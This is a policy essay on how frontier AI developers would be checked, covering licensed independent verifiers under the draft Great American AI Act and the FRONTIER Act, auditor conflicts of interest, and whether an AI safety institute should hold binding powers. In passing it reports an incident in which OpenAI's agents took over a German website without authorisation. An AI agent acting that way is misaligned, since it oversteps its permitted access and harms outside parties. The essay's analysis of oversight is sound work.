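The draft Great American AI Act would leave most of the checking to private firms. Its developer duties largely mirror existing state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but its licensing of the firms is more unusual. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would license the firms as "independent verification organisations". Every developer of advanced models with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one and give it enough access to do the job. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. It would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the attorney general.

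CAISI would therefore regulate auditors rather than developers. It could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods, and charge fees to verifiers and large developers on top of its $100 million a year. Transformer notes that the draft does not require developers to adopt their verifier's recommendations.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced this part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security instead of CAISI. Only the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would need a verifier. Smaller ones, down to $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending, would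 need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own framework.

The verifier would report at least every six months, and each report would start a timetable:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations |
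| 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends the under secretary this opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

The developer could still reject the advice but would have to do so in writing, with the government watching. Missing a step could cost it up to $1 million a day. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days, and for longer after a formal finding. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary first but could ignore the advice. A developer that defied a suspension order could owe up to $10 million a day.

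The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. Even if that verifier was licensed on the day the rules were finished, the requirement to hire one might not take effect until 18 months after the act passed.

The main weakness of private auditing is that the developer chooses and pays the firm that judges it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings.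 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

A safety framework is harder to recheck than chimney emissions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who hires them. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the remedy by requiring conflict-of-interest rules and letting the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. The developer would still choose the verifier. Congress could fix this by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fund that all the developers pay into.

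The bill also protects a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, because one accident could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only incentive for verifiers to be careful. An institute could strengthen that threat by retesting a sample of the models that verifiers had assessed, and CAISI could usefully do this if it lost the licensing role.

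### The case for a tester without powers

An institute's managers can accept that the state needs binding powers and still argue that another body should hold them. The argument has three premises:

- Developers are more candid with a body that cannot punish them.
- Candour reveals more than compulsion would.
- Someone else can act on the findings.

The argument holds only if all three premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an independent 0.7 chance of being true should give the whole argument only about a 0.34 chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Even if the argument fails, the institute might be better off without powers for some other reason, such as the cost of employing lawyers.

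### Whether developers are more candid with a body that cannot punish them

The best-known evidence comes from American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, invited pilots to report their own mistakes. The FAA recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to their regulator, so in 1976 it arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing any report, and has received more than two million reports since then.

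However, pilots also report because the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This incentive would not exist if the FAA had no penalties to waive. The scheme therefore supports having separate bodies receive reports and impose penalties, but not doing without penalties.

A company also has more to fear than an individual pilot does. Even if an institute can't fine it, bad news can reach customers, investors and rivals. OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had taken over a German website and did not disclose it, at a time when the US had no regulator of advanced AI. The institute's government may also have other ways to hurt the company. CAISI cannot punish Anthropic, but the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. A developer deciding what to tell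 CAISI therefore has to consider what the whole department might do.

Supporters of the argument can reply that the law should stop the testing body from passing its findings to the body that punishes developers, as Lieu's bill would. To be workable, such a law needs an exception for imminent harm, so that officials could still act on the most urgent findings.

Banking gives reason to doubt that binding powers would make developers less candid. Central bank supervisors can fine or close a bank, yet banks talk to them continuously and show them documents they show nobody else. Banks have no choice about the relationship, and a supervisor who later finds that a bank hid something can make things difficult for it. This candour depends on the supervisor's power, and it may be less complete than voluntary candour, since bankers have sometimes hidden large losses from supervisors for years.

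### Whether candour reveals more than compulsion

A regulator that makes a legal demand gets only what it requests, so the official writing the demand has to know what to request. A company's engineers might volunteer that a safeguard fails in long conversations, or that they abandoned a test because the results worried them, but a regulator would be unlikely to ask about either in a letter. Regular meetings, like those AISI had with OpenAI in 2025, give engineers a chance to mention such things. Lawyers usually draft a company's answers to a regulator, and they are likely to advise saying no more than the law requires.

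Voluntary candour has a selection problem, though. Careful companies are likely to volunteer the most, and the public needs to know most about the careless ones. Some invented numbers show how this can outweigh the better conversations. Suppose five developers each have ten serious weaknesses. Three cooperate with an institute, which learns of eight weaknesses at each, while the other two refuse. A regulator with legal powers learns of only five at each company, but it can examine all five companies:

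Voluntary: 3 × 8 = 24
Compulsory: 5 × 5 = 25

The two approaches yield almost the same number. The voluntary approach would yield 32, far more than the other, if a fourth company cooperated, but only 16 if one of the three dropped out. An official choosing between them should therefore consider how many developers will cooperate in a bad year, such as one in which a foreign government asks them not to.

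A government can make access to the model compulsory, so that no developer can avoid testing, while keeping conversations about unfinished work voluntary and confidential. The AI Office seems to be trying something similar by combining informal talks with formal requests. Neither the office nor the companies have published what they discussed, so it is still unknown whether the threat of a formal request makes those talks less open.

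### Whether anyone else can act on the findings

This premise is true in some countries and false in others. In South Korea, the ministry that oversees the institute also enforces the AI Basic Act. In the UK, no body has the power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, which is why the committee wanted a new regulator. In the United States, the commerce secretary could use export controls but didn't have to read CAISI's results first.

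Developers have repaired many weaknesses that institutes reported. Defenders can act too, as when the NCSC told British organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online. These responses work well for flaws that are cheap to fix, but they are much weaker when the right step is to delay a profitable model.

Several American bills would give an official the power to impose a delay. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The official who gives the order would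 depend on evidence that another department gathered.

A separate regulator works only if the institute passes on the right information. The regulator has to repeat the institute's tests if it receives none of the findings, but if the institute passes on everything, developers will treat its staff as the regulator's inspectors and become more guarded. The law could list the findings that the institute must report, such as a model that has attacked outside systems or a serious weakness that the developer has left unfixed for 90 days, so that developers know in advance what will stay confidential. Developers would be somewhat less candid with the institute about the listed subjects, but those are the ones on which a government should rely least on goodwill.

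### The American transport safety board

People who want an investigator without regulatory powers often use the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose recommendations are not binding, as a model. But Congress gave the board strong investigative powers: its staff can enter accident sites, remove wreckage for testing, inspect company records and issue subpoenas to witnesses that a court can enforce. An AI safety institute modelled on the board would therefore have more legal power than AISI or CAISI has now.

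The board also encourages candour. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to contribute experts to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. People who sue for damages over an accident can't use the board's report as evidence. Companies want to take part because they learn early what went wrong. The board can exclude a company that breaks the rules, as it did in 2018 when Tesla released information about a fatal crash that the board was still investigating.

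Every recommendation goes into a public database that shows whether the recipient has accepted it. For years the board has reported an overall acceptance rate of a little more than 80%, but that rate covers roughly 15,000 recommendations since 1967, so it is a poor measure of current acceptance. If recipients rejected all of the next 100, it would fall from 82% to only about 81.5%. The board may also avoid some proposals that nobody would accept. Still, an institute that published a similar record would give legislators far more information than they have now.

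The comparison fails in several ways. The board usually investigates after an accident, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants an explanation, whereas an institute tries to prevent a disaster that may never have happened before. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a recommendation made after a two-year investigation is still useful, but a developer will have replaced an AI model several times in those two years.

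The most important difference is that the board works alongside regulators. Many of its recommendations go to bodies such as the FAA, which can make them compulsory, and companies know this when they decide how to respond. Companies can still ignore the board. In 2017 it asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five replied, but Tesla had still not formally done so four years later. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention, but only after an investigation by the road safety regulator, which can order recalls. The recall was not exactly what the board had wanted.

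### Voluntary cooperation and the threat of law

A general explanation in political science is that companies cooperate with bodies that can't compel them because they expect a voluntary arrangement to prevent a law they would like less. Fritz Scharpf wrote of negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the parties know that the state could impose a solution if they fail to agree. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied the idea to industry self-regulation in a 2008 article.

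The value of cooperation to such a company depends on how far it lowers the chance of a law. In the earlier example of a law that would cost a developer 10 units, cooperation saved an expected 4. It saves only half a unit if the chance falls from 0.05 to 0, or from 0.95 to 0.9, and a company that would have to spend more than that on cooperating refuses. The threat of a law therefore works best when the company believes that its own behaviour will decide whether the law passes. Ministers give companies less reason to cooperate if they keep promising a bill and postponing it, or if they announce that they will legislate whatever happens.

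The American chemical industry shows how a voluntary scheme can fail without penalties. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry's trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In a 2000 article, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members did not reduce their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and seemed to reduce them more slowly. At the time, the programme had no real sanctions for members that ignored its rules, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without complying.

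An institute without powers can still strengthen the threat of law by helping the government understand the technology well enough to write a law that developers would take seriously. This partly solves a problem that Héritier and Lehmkuhl's argument raises for weak governments. Such governments most need voluntary help because they lack expertise, but companies have little to fear from a state that couldn't draft or enforce a workable rule.

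A legislature can also write the threat of binding powers into the act that establishes the institute. Testing would start as voluntary, but if the institute certified that a developer had refused a reasonable request, a regulator could then demand access to that developer's models. The UK did something similar for supermarkets. A 2013 act created an adjudicator to protect their suppliers, but the adjudicator couldn't fine a supermarket until ministers set a maximum penalty, which they did in 2015.

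For AI, the trigger should depend on the institute's certificate rather than a minister's choice, because a minister who wants good relations with Washington might never use the power. Even an automatic power has limits when the developer is abroad. A British regulator could bar a company from selling a model in the UK until AISI had tested it. If the White House had asked the company not to share that model, the company would have to disobey its own government or give up the British market, and it might well give up the market.
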